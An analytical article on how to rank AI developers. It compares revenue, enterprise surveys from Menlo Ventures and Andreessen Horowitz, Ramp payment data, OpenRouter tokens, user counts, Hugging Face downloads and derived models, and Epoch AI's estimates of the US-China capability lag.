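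Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba also combines AI with a large existing business. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot mainly make models, but they publish the weights of most of them. Other companies can then host those models and charge for access, often without paying the developer anything. Partly for this reason, and partly because their own prices are low, DeepSeek and Moonshot tend to rank lower by revenue than by capability.

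### When revenue and capability disagreed

The argument for revenue is that customers test models on their own work and stop paying for ones that don't perform well. Pay-as-you-go customers can switch especially quickly. If this is right, the developer with the best model should soon have the most revenue, or at least the fastest revenue growth.

OpenAI held the record on the ECI for the first 69 of the 91 days from April to June 2026, losing it on 9 June. Yet Anthropic's revenue that quarter was over 70% higher than OpenAI's, and had grown by more than 140% from the quarter before.

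A Wall Street Journal report, summarised by PYMNTS, attributes part of this to the popularity of Anthropic's coding tool. Companies pay a lot for programming, and Anthropic's models have tended to be better at agent work than their general scores suggest. Its customers may have been choosing the more capable model for their purposes, even though OpenAI had the higher general score. Distribution probably helped too, because a company that already has an Amazon or Google account can start using Claude without a new supplier. Some of those sales would therefore have gone to any good model that the cloud companies offered.

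(Anthropic was also holding back Mythos for part of that quarter. If Mythos was the strongest model in existence, revenue and capability pointed to the same developer after all, but customers had mostly paid for other models.)

Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter but took the ECI record only in the last weeks of that quarter. Its revenue growth then slowed, even though Claude Fable 5 held the record through July and August. This sequence doesn't fit the usual objection that revenue trails capability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a period of weaker practical quality in Anthropic's models relative to its competitors' models. He writes that people disliked several Claude Opus models, that Fable's data retention rules caused problems, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Astra came out in September, so it can explain only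 the end of the slowdown.

His account supports using revenue to measure how useful customers find a model, but counts against using it in place of a capability index. Even that is uncertain, because OpenAI was cutting prices at the same time, and some people think business customers use less AI in summer.

Revenue also depends on how much a developer can sell. In its filing, Anthropic describes itself as "compute-constrained", with more demand than its computing power can serve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. For a developer in that position, an extra data centre raises revenue even if the model stays the same. If two such developers had equally good models, the one with more computing power would rank higher on revenue.

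Revenue can also depend on a few large contracts. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but this doesn't explain its lead over OpenAI. If all five had left before the third quarter, Anthropic would still have booked nearly $13 billion.

### Revenue and the next model

Even if revenue is a poor measure of who has the best model today, it might predict who will have the best one later, because it can fund the large amount of computing power that training requires. Anthropic's accounts show $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion spent on computing to serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least another $5.9 billion of computing went to training, research and internal use. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of every dollar, which could cover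 most of its research spending.

A developer can spend heavily without such a surplus, as OpenAI does. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so its costs were about $21 billion. Anthropic lost only $0.6 billion, which implies costs of about $17.5 billion. OpenAI spent more than Anthropic while earning $7 billion less, and investors covered the difference. Google and Meta can pay for training with their advertising income, whether or not anyone buys access to Gemini or Muse.

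Anthropic has relied on investors too. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company's listing and a private sale of shares together raised over $107 billion, more than three times its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Revenue still matters, since investors probably wouldn't have paid so much for a company whose sales weren't growing. But it affects how much a company can raise through investors' expectations, which can change faster than sales.

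Revenue will become more important as Anthropic's spending commitments come due. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That total equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, while its current revenue is about $68 billion a year. Without much higher sales, Anthropic will have to raise more money or use less computing power than it planned.

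Any effect of revenue on capability is delayed, because Anthropic buys computing power 12 to 18 months before using it. When it ordered much of the computing power it used in early 2026, its revenue was a fraction of OpenAI's. The revenue lead it gained in the second quarter of 2026 should affect its supply of computing power mainly from the second half of 2027.

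## Enterprise share, API traffic and user numbers

Customer surveys and spending records can also cover developers such as Google, which disclose little about their AI income in their accounts.

Two investment firms surveyed companies in late 2025, and each found that an AI developer it had invested in received the largest share of spending on models. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on model APIs and OpenAI 27%. Andreessen Horowitz estimated that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models.

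### Two surveys with opposite leaders

| | Menlo Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Respondents | 495 people who make AI decisions at US companies | 100 senior executives at very large companies, most of them multinational |
| Startups | Included in the weighting | Excluded |
| Basis of the shares | Share of AI workloads on each model, converted to spending | Spending on models, as respondents reported it |
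| Leader | Anthropic, 40% | OpenAI, about 56% |
| Investor in | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Menlo's respondents reported the share of their AI workloads that ran on each model, not how many dollars they paid each developer (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each application and compared the results with public financial figures. The shares cover only API use. Menlo counts products such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work separately, as applications.

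*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) describes the Andreessen Horowitz survey, which covers models that companies buy through cloud providers as well as directly from developers. In the sample, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. An outside vendor picked the respondents from its own database, not at random, and they may be further along with AI than most large companies.

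Leaving out startups probably matters a lot, because a few buyers accounted for much of Anthropic's sales. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to Reuters, as cited in Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), a reposted article and a weak source. The article suggests they were Cursor, a coding startup, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. A sample of 100 large companies that excludes startups can't include Cursor and probably doesn't include Microsoft.

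As a rough estimate from Menlo's figures, removing a quarter of Anthropic's sales would shrink the market from 100 to 90, lower Anthropic's share to 33% (30/90) and raise OpenAI's to 30% (27/90). This assumes that the two customers bought nothing from OpenAI. Those two customers could therefore account for most of Anthropic's 13-point lead.

Leaving out all coding would probably put OpenAI ahead. Menlo gives Anthropic 54% of the coding market and OpenAI 21%. If coding made up half of API spending, Anthropic would have (40 − 0.5 × 54) / 0.5 = 26% of everything else, and OpenAI would have 33%. But this can't explain a 56% share for OpenAI, which would have only about 44% of the rest even if coding were so large that Anthropic sold nothing else. The survey by Wang and colleagues also included coding at large companies, so the real effect must be smaller.

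Large companies' older ties to OpenAI could explain some of the remaining gap. In the Andreessen Horowitz sample, 75% of Anthropic's customers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, while 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2. Many companies had adopted older OpenAI models early on and still used them because they worked well enough. A developer's share at such companies depends partly on whether it had the best model when they first bought one.

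Both firms disclose their stakes, but outsiders can't measure how much these affected the results. OpenAI led in other data from around that time, which measured use rather than spending. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for logging requests to models, reported shares for more than 20,000 organisations in September 2025: 55.3% for OpenAI, 13.1% for Google and 7.3% for Anthropic. The data firm Yipit, which tracks about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, found that around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic.

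Anthropic's accounts give some reason to doubt Menlo's estimate. Menlo valued the API market at $12.5 billion in 2025, so a 40% share would be $5.0 billion, but Anthropic booked only $4.6 billion that year from all its products. The figures are compatible if Menlo's total is a late-2025 rate scaled up to a year, since Anthropic's sales were growing quickly.

OpenAI probably had more customers than Anthropic at the end of 2025, especially large ones. Anthropic may still have led in API spending because a small number of companies bought so much from it.

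### Menlo's series and the 2026 figures

Menlo had already put Anthropic ahead in July 2025, but that edition measured shares by "the proportion of production AI usage, not spend" (Menlo Ventures, 2025, footnote). The survey covered 150 technical leaders at startups and at companies with 5,000 or more employees.

| Menlo edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
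| July 2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | Use |
| December 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | Spending, estimated from use |
| November 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Spending |

Menlo blurred the distinction from the start. In the press release *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), Menlo Ventures partner Tim Tully mentions spending of over $8 billion and says in the same sentence that Anthropic is "capturing the majority share". Menlo's 32% figure for Anthropic was neither a majority nor a share of spending.

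In December, Menlo again asked about workloads but called the result spending. Some of Anthropic's eight-point rise could therefore come from the new definition or the different sample. The December shares may also have been closer to use than to spending. Menlo put open-weight models at 11% of the market in that edition, but its 2026 edition puts them at 11% of tokens and only 6% of spending for September 2025.

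Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) came out on 3 November. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, the polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September. The Russian article *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026) reports that they were together responsible for more than $4 billion of spending. Menlo again combined their answers with public accounts and outside data. Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55%. A change of method is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase, especially since Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in total revenue that year.

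EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* gives the 2026 shares forecast by executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey as 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google. These differ from Menlo's figures, but the executives were predicting for large companies only, so Menlo's figures don't show that they were wrong. For the forecast to be right, though, Google would need to have done far better at those companies than in Menlo's sample.

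An August 2026 survey measured which platform 162 companies mainly used to coordinate their agents, and OpenAI still came first with 33%, ahead of Google with 24% and Anthropic with 11% (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). This result is compatible with Menlo's, because a company can coordinate its agents on one developer's platform and spend more on another's models. Since "leading in enterprise AI" could refer to either measure, one survey can't settle which developer leads.

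### Card payments and invoices

Payment records don't depend on executives knowing which models their staff use. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays invoices for more than 85,000 American businesses, publishes the share of them that pay for AI each month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid xAI.

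Ramp's data put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business adoption from either April or May 2026, depending on the method. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic took the lead in April. The following month, Ramp changed its method to capture more of large companies' spending. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) gives the May shares and their changes since April, so readers can calculate the April shares under the new method.

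| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% | Old |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | Old |
| April 2026 | 38.5% | 39.6% | New, calculated |
| May 2026 | 41.0% | 39.5% | New |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | New |

Under the new method, OpenAI was still about a point ahead in April. A chart that joined figures from the two methods would also show OpenAI gaining seven points between April and May, although its share fell slightly.

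The index counts a company with one $20 subscription the same as one that spends millions, so an AI provider's share of customers can differ widely from its share of spending. Just 1% of the businesses on Ramp account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, 6.3% of businesses paid xAI, but Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* reports that Grok received only 2.2% of AI spending.

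Ramp's price data give a rough idea of how OpenAI and Anthropic split the money. On one update of its dashboard, apparently from autumn 2026, businesses paid an average of $0.46 per million tokens for OpenAI's models, $0.61 for Anthropic's and $0.56 for the two combined. If the combined price is an average over all tokens, Anthropic must have supplied about two thirds of them:

0.67 × $0.61 + 0.33 × $0.46 ≈ $0.56

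Anthropic's share of the two companies' token revenue was then 0.67 × 0.61 / 0.56, or about 73%. Because the prices are rounded, the true figure could be between about 67% and 78%. Menlo's 2026 shares imply 55 / (55 + 31) = 64%, just below that range. So Anthropic led by only four points in number of paying businesses, but probably by well over ten points in API spending.

Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) acknowledges that its customers are more tech-forward than most American companies and that its data miss free tools and personal accounts. This omission affects Google most. Only 4.3% of businesses paid Google for AI in December 2025, but Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* says this figure is probably too low, because many get Gemini at no extra charge with Google's office software.

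Ramp also has indirect ties to the companies it tracks. Freedom Bunker lists several investment firms that have backed both Ramp and Anthropic. Shared investors aren't evidence that Ramp altered anything, and Ramp's economist has published several articles on why AI spending may disappoint investors. By his figures, Anthropic's token sales grew by only 0.5% in October and OpenAI's by 2.1%.

Yipit's panel covers larger companies than Ramp's data, which helps explain why 55% of its companies used Anthropic when Ramp's figure was under 17%. A company with thousands of employees is more likely to have at least one team that pays for Claude. Adoption is therefore a poor way to rank developers by their use at large companies, nearly all of which may eventually pay every major developer. Yipit's revenue data are more informative for these companies. In those data, the top 1% of Anthropic's customers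 accounted for 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier.

### Tokens through a routing service

OpenRouter, the routing service where Heffernan often saw Chinese models rank first, counts tokens directly, so its rankings don't rely on memory or invoices. But it counts only the traffic that passes through it, so it would miss a company's heavy use of Claude or GPT if the company bought access from the developer or a cloud provider.

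OpenRouter's customers appear to be unusual. According to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI in June 2026 used platforms like it. Their median AI spending was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median business paying for AI. Among these platform users, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. Much of their use of American models could therefore be missing from OpenRouter's count, while Chinese models appear in it.

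Agents now generate about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, and their traffic has grown 37-fold since February, according to the Menlo report. One agent running overnight can use more tokens than many people asking short questions. Wordy models also have higher token counts for the same work. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 used nearly three times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra to get the same score on the Artificial Analysis index.

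Cheap models can lead by tokens and still earn little. Suppose a cheap model handles 60% of all tokens at one tenth of its only rival's price. If the rival charges $1 per million tokens, then for every 100 million tokens

- the cheap model earns 60 × $0.10 = $6
- the rival earns 40 × $1.00 = $40

The cheap model's share of spending is 6/46, or about 13%. It leads by 20 percentage points on tokens but trails by 74 on spending. At that price, it would need 91% of the tokens to account for half of spending.

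Open-weight models are a real example. In September 2026 they handled 19% of American companies' tokens in Menlo's estimate, at an average of $0.13 per million, while closed models cost about $0.70. Their share of spending should therefore be

(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

which is the share Menlo reports. A year earlier they had 11% of tokens and 6% of spending. Their share of use rose and their share of spending fell, because their average price dropped to about a third of what it had been. An analyst could use the same report to argue that open-weight models were gaining on the closed ones or losing to them.

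Chinese models received 89% of that open-weight spending. Moonshot's Kimi alone took 61%, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, Z.ai's GLM with 11% and Alibaba's Qwen with 3%, while Meta's Llama had 7%. Since open-weight models get only 4% of all model spending, Kimi's share of the total is about 2.4% and DeepSeek's is 0.6%. (Some of that money may go to the companies that host the models.)

Price also affects comparisons between models from the same developer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the most expensive American models, such as Claude Opus, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, handled 45% of tokens in late summer. In September this group, which by then included GPT-6 Astra, received 67.7% of spending. Spending is therefore a better measure of whose frontier models customers value, while tokens show more about who supplies most everyday work.

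### User numbers

OpenAI says it serves 1.2 billion users a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), another repost. About one in twelve of them pays. Outsiders can't check how the company counts people with several accounts.

This number alone doesn't put OpenAI first, because a fair comparison would need rivals' counts for the same period and with the same definition of a user. Monthly counts are higher than weekly ones because they include people who come back less often. If 400 million people each opened an app once every four weeks, spread evenly across the weeks, its owner could report 400 million users for the four weeks but only 100 million for any single week.

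The definition matters even more for Google and Meta, which can put AI into products that people already use. Someone who searches for a restaurant and reads an AI-written summary above the results has used Gemini in some sense, but hasn't chosen it over ChatGPT. Counting these people would measure the reach of Google's search engine more than the appeal of its model.

User counts also miss most of Anthropic's business. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, and much of that reaches people through other companies' software. In 2025, Cursor and GitHub Copilot accounted for roughly $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion run rate, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites VentureBeat. A programmer who uses Claude in Cursor all day may never open Anthropic's own app, so may not appear in any count of Claude's users.

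## Downloads of open-weight models

User counts leave out people who run a model on their own machines, without the developer's app or API. The usual measure of this use is downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models led with about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). CCPIT is a Chinese trade-promotion body, but it took these figures from a Hugging Face report.

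Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads of its AI models. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) described these as downloads from the past six months and compared them with the figures for Google and Meta. But according to CCPIT, the 3 billion is a cumulative total from all download sites, while the other two figures cover only Hugging Face downloads in 2026. On the same basis, Alibaba's Qwen models had about five times as many downloads as Google's, not seven times as many.

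### What counts as a download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files. To avoid counting one download several times, the site counts only requests for certain files, by default a small settings file called config.json, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. Every request for that file counts, including requests for only the file's details. A program that checks for updates could therefore add a download each time it starts, even if it never fetches the weights again.

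The site's rules for counting downloads vary by file format. GGUF files, which many people use to run models on ordinary computers, each contain a complete model, and the site counts every one, so downloading a folder with five GGUF versions of a model adds five downloads. The rules can also miss real downloads. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer complained that the site ignored downloads of the actual model but counted requests for a dummy settings file.

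The public download figure for each model covers the last 30 days. Hugging Face also provides an all-time total, which researchers can save daily to build a history. One user who did this reported that some totals had dropped overnight (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*). A count of all past downloads should never fall, so Hugging Face may be revising its figures.

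Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* states that download figures include repeat downloads by the same user, so a server that fetches a model a thousand times adds a thousand downloads. Automated software tests account for many repeat downloads, often of small, old models that load quickly. For example, tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, fetch OPT-125M, a small model from Meta that few people use outside testing.

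A few models can dominate the download totals. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare them. It had 255.4 million downloads, probably over 30 days, which is more than Meta's total for 2026 up to mid-August.

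Download counts capture little of other kinds of use. A company can download a model once, keep its own copy and serve millions of customers from it. The counts also exclude downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. In January 2026, a month after its release, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash handled 27.2% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter without a comparable number of downloads.

### When Chinese models overtook American ones

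*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful attempt to remove repeated downloads. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

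Outdated software keeps loading old models, so the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. On this basis, American developers had 27.5% of downloads over the whole period and Chinese developers had 6.3%. But among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers led with 17.1%, compared with 15.8% for American developers.

China's lead of 1.3 percentage points is small compared with the share of downloads that has no clear nationality. Models from individual users received 33.8% of the recent downloads, and models from international or online groups received another 23.8%. One of these groups, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than any company. Many of the models from these users and groups are compressed or converted copies of someone else's. Longpre and colleagues did not credit every copy to its original developer in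 these totals, and doing so could have increased China's lead or eliminated it.

Repeated downloads make China's lead look much larger. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* credits the same study but gives China 44.2% of downloads and the United States 27.9%. Those figures probably come from the study's online dashboard, which uses public counts without removing repeats. The dashboard shows 2.7 billion downloads for China alone, more than the 2.2 billion in the paper's worldwide count over five years. China has 58% more downloads than the United States by the dashboard's count and 8% more by the paper's.

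The second major study, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), covers only language models. Longpre and colleagues included models for images, speech and search, and text generators accounted for only about a fifth of the 2025 downloads in the sample they examined most closely. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, so their count better reflects competition between frontier developers. They don't remove repeated downloads by the same user.

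By their count, Chinese models had 97 million cumulative downloads in March 2025 and American models had 177 million. A year later, Chinese models had 1.15 billion and American models had 723 million. China took the cumulative lead in late July 2025, so its monthly downloads must have overtaken America's earlier. Between March and August, China went from 80 million downloads behind to 23 million ahead, an average gain of about 21 million a month.

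| Count | When China passed the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of recent models of all kinds, without repeats | In the year to August 2025 | Longpre and colleagues |
| New models derived from Chinese or American ones | Probably by spring 2025 | Lambert and Brand |
| Cumulative downloads of language models | Late July 2025 | Lambert and Brand |
| Cumulative downloads of Qwen compared with Llama | September 2025 | Lambert and Brand |

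The size of the lead since then is less certain than its date. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not afterwards, so some of the later growth could be automated traffic. That would affect every country, but small models attract the most automated downloads, and most of the popular small models are Qwen's. (They also give two totals for their tracked models up to March 2026, 2.04 billion and "over 3 billion". The filter may explain the difference.)

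Qwen accounts for most of China's total. By March 2026 it had 942 million cumulative downloads and Llama had 476 million. DeepSeek had 128 million in January, when it overtook the French developer Mistral. Without Qwen, China's total in March would have been about 210 million, far below that of the United States.

Even Qwen's lead over DeepSeek depends on how researchers count downloads. In Longpre and colleagues' data, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads of recent models and Qwen 4.6%. One likely reason the two studies disagree is repeated downloads of small Qwen models. Another is that many people may have used converted copies of Qwen, which Longpre and colleagues credited to whoever uploaded them.

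Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes the Nemotron models, confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face had published its latest counts three weeks earlier, and both studies are older, so the purchase can't have affected them. But once the deal closes, a company with models in the ranking will own the site that counts downloads. Outsiders can save the public totals every day and look for sudden changes, but they can't check the totals against the server logs.

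### Leaving out small models

Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded language models in each of seven size classes as of 23 May 2026. The table shows these models' total downloads, in millions, by the developer's country.

| Parameters | Chinese | American | European or unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 186 | 87 | 26 |
| 1–5 billion | 681 | 163 | 0 |
| 7–9 billion | 292 | 268 | 90 |
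| 10–50 billion | 136 | 119 | 21 |
| 50–100 billion | 39 | 48 | 0 |
| 100–250 billion | 20 | 38 | 21 |
| Over 250 billion | 95 | 25 | 0 |

Chinese models have 1,448 million downloads, almost twice the 747 million for American models. Among models with at least 5 billion parameters, the lead shrinks to about 17%, or 581 million against 497 million. American models are slightly ahead between 10 and 250 billion parameters. These totals cover only the top ten models in each size class, but including less popular models is unlikely to change the pattern much.

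China leads again among the largest models, with nearly four times as many downloads. DeepSeek accounts for three quarters of Chinese downloads in this class, and Qwen for only 4%. This class is the most relevant to who leads the frontier, since the most capable open-weight models tend to be very large. But the whole class has fewer downloads than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model that still leads the 7–9 billion parameter class with 152 million.

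Some of the demand for small models is real. Phones and ordinary laptops can't run anything larger, and Hugging Face (2026) notes that models with only hundreds of millions of parameters handle search, tagging and document processing. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million parameters or fewer. Qwen's lead in this class matters to someone choosing a model to run on a phone, but it has little bearing on who could build the most powerful system.

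Lambert and Brand also propose a measure that adjusts for size and age, the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM = model's downloads after *t* days / tenth-highest downloads in its size class after *t* days

For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads after 60 days. The tenth-highest figure for models of its size at that age was about 1.5 million, so its RAM was a little over 4.

On this measure, some American models look much stronger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a RAM of about 20 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B had a RAM of 11 after 60 days, compared with 6.7 for the similarly sized Qwen3.5-122B. Among larger models, DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout the period Lambert and Brand tracked, while Z.ai's GLM-5 reached 20 after a month and then dropped to 7.4.

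RAM works best for comparing models within one class. The 100–250 billion class has few popular models, so a new release can get many times the downloads of the tenth-place model even if its total is modest. The metric also favours recent releases, because it compares them with models released when people downloaded fewer open models overall.

### Derived models

Developers can train an open-weight model further on their own data, for example to answer questions about Portuguese law. This is called fine-tuning, and the result is a derived model. Whoever uploads it can name the original in a "base model" tag, which lets researchers count how many models others have built on Qwen or Llama. Making a derived model takes more effort than requesting a file, so this count is better evidence of use than a download count.

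Lambert and Brand count only derived models with more than five downloads and exclude copies converted to formats such as GGUF. Alibaba's share of new derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. The share of European models, mostly Mistral's, fell from 58% to 4% over about two years.

It is unclear when Qwen took the lead. According to the report, Qwen became the most popular base model as early as June 2024, but that month's jump was mostly spam, and Meta peaked two months later. Qwen's lasting rise began with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, and its share has been at least 40% since May 2025.

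DeepSeek does far worse by new derived models than by downloads. Chinese models accounted for 70% of new derived models in February 2026 and Qwen alone for 69%, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and all other Chinese developers shared about 1%. Meta and Google had roughly 10% each. A likely reason is that DeepSeek's main models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and few people have the hardware to fine-tune them.

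DeepSeek's smaller models also show why it can be hard to assign a model to one country. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason more like its own R1. Its 4.6 million downloads count toward China's total, but as a derived model it is evidence of Llama's influence.

All-time totals favour older developers more than monthly shares do. The table compares derived-model counts with download figures. Both come from Hugging Face's August 2026 report, the counts as quoted by Constellation Research and the download figures as cited by CCPIT.

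| Developer | Downloads in 2026, to mid-August | Derived models, all years |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | about 58,000 |

The order is the same, but Alibaba's lead over Google shrinks from nearly 5:1 to less than 2:1, and its lead over Meta from 9:1 to 2.6:1. This is partly because people have been building on Google's and Meta's models for longer. Automated downloads probably contribute too, since they raise Qwen's download total without producing new models.

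These totals also depend on how a derived model is defined. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. By August, Alibaba was claiming more than 300,000, twice Hugging Face's figure for that month, and may have been using the broader definition. A hobbyist's experiment also counts as much as a widely used product, and about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads.

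### Downloads and capability

Both measures can show whose models other developers build on. This gives those companies influence, because software written for Alibaba's Qwen is easier to move to the next Qwen model than to a competitor's. By this standard Alibaba leads, and China leads the United States, although the margin varies greatly with the counting method.

Neither measure can show who has the most capable model. The leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models are closed, so they have no downloads. OpenAI appears in Lambert and Brand's ranking of language models only because of gpt-oss, which is much weaker than OpenAI's flagship models. In Longpre and colleagues' wider data, OpenAI's popularity comes largely from older models for images and speech. A country whose best developers keep their models closed could rank low on downloads and still lead at the frontier.

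The most capable open-weight models may not be the most downloaded. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an earlier article based on the ATOM data, argued that the United States could have the smartest open models again in 2026 even if people used them far less. A developer can also lose downloads by changing its strategy. Meta's share of downloads fell after Llama 4, but it now focuses on its Muse models, which do far better on Arena.

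Moonshot had the highest ECI score of any Chinese developer in September 2026, and Menlo estimated that most of American companies' spending on open-weight models went to Moonshot's Kimi models. But Kimi-K2.5 had only 11.7 million downloads by May, about a ninth as many as Qwen3-0.6B, one of Alibaba's smallest models.

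## Estimating the gap between American and Chinese developers

Chinese developers lead in downloads of open-weight models, but every model that has held the ECI record came from an American company. Analysts usually express the American lead as a lag, meaning how long ago the leader first had the follower's current capability. Estimates for 2026 range from just over one month to about nine months. A few contradict each other, but most differ because the analysts compared different models, tested different skills or measured the time differently.

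### Counting the lag in months

Epoch AI computes the lag between the two countries from ECI scores:

1. For a given day, take the highest score of any Chinese model released by then.
2. Find the last day on which the best American model scored no more than one point above it.
3. Count the time between the two days.
4. Repeat this for every day since 2023 and average the results.

The one-point allowance treats nearly equal scores as a tie.

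On 1 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score in Epoch AI's table was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. With the one-point allowance, an American model needed more than 146.3 to count as ahead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the American leader in early April 2025, scored 144.0. The first model to pass the threshold was OpenAI's o3, which came out on 16 April with a score of 146.8. That was 229 days before 1 December, so the lag was about 7.5 months.

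The lag on any single day is very uncertain because the scores are uncertain. Qwen3-Max's interval runs from 139.8 to 153.2. American developers had passed the low end with OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December 2024, giving a lag of about 11.5 months. At the high end, Qwen3-Max would have been within a point of Gemini 3 Pro, the American leader that day, and there would have been no lag. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, had almost the same score and a narrower interval, from 141.9 to 148.4. That interval gives a lag of about eight months at the low end and four at the high end, which is probably a fairer estimate of the error.

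Over all days since 2023, the average lag is seven months, with a range from four to 14. The newest models in the table date from December 2025, so the average doesn't cover 2026. The lag reached 14 months because it grew every day until a Chinese model beat GPT-4 in May 2024.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale between any two Chinese releases. Alibaba had already reached 145.3 in late July 2025, and no Chinese developer improved on that by 1 December, so the lag grew by more than four months in between. Anyone who measures it on the day of a big Chinese release will get an unusually short lag. (Counting this way gives 3.3 months for late July, less than Epoch AI's stated minimum of four. Its scores or dates may have been slightly different when it ran the analysis.)

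### Why months and points can disagree

The frontier moves in steps, because it rises only when a developer releases a better model. On 17 November 2025, the best American model was 5.1 points ahead of the best Chinese one. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, and the lead rose to 8.7 points, while the time lag grew by only one day. Between releases, the lead in points stays the same while the time lag keeps growing.

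Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones (90% interval 7 to 11 points). Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries.

Four months seems short for an 8-point gap. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which also differ by about 8 points, eight and a half months apart. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points takes about seven months.

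Part of the difference comes from a lenient rule for ties. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recomputed the index. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. A model that is probably worse can therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

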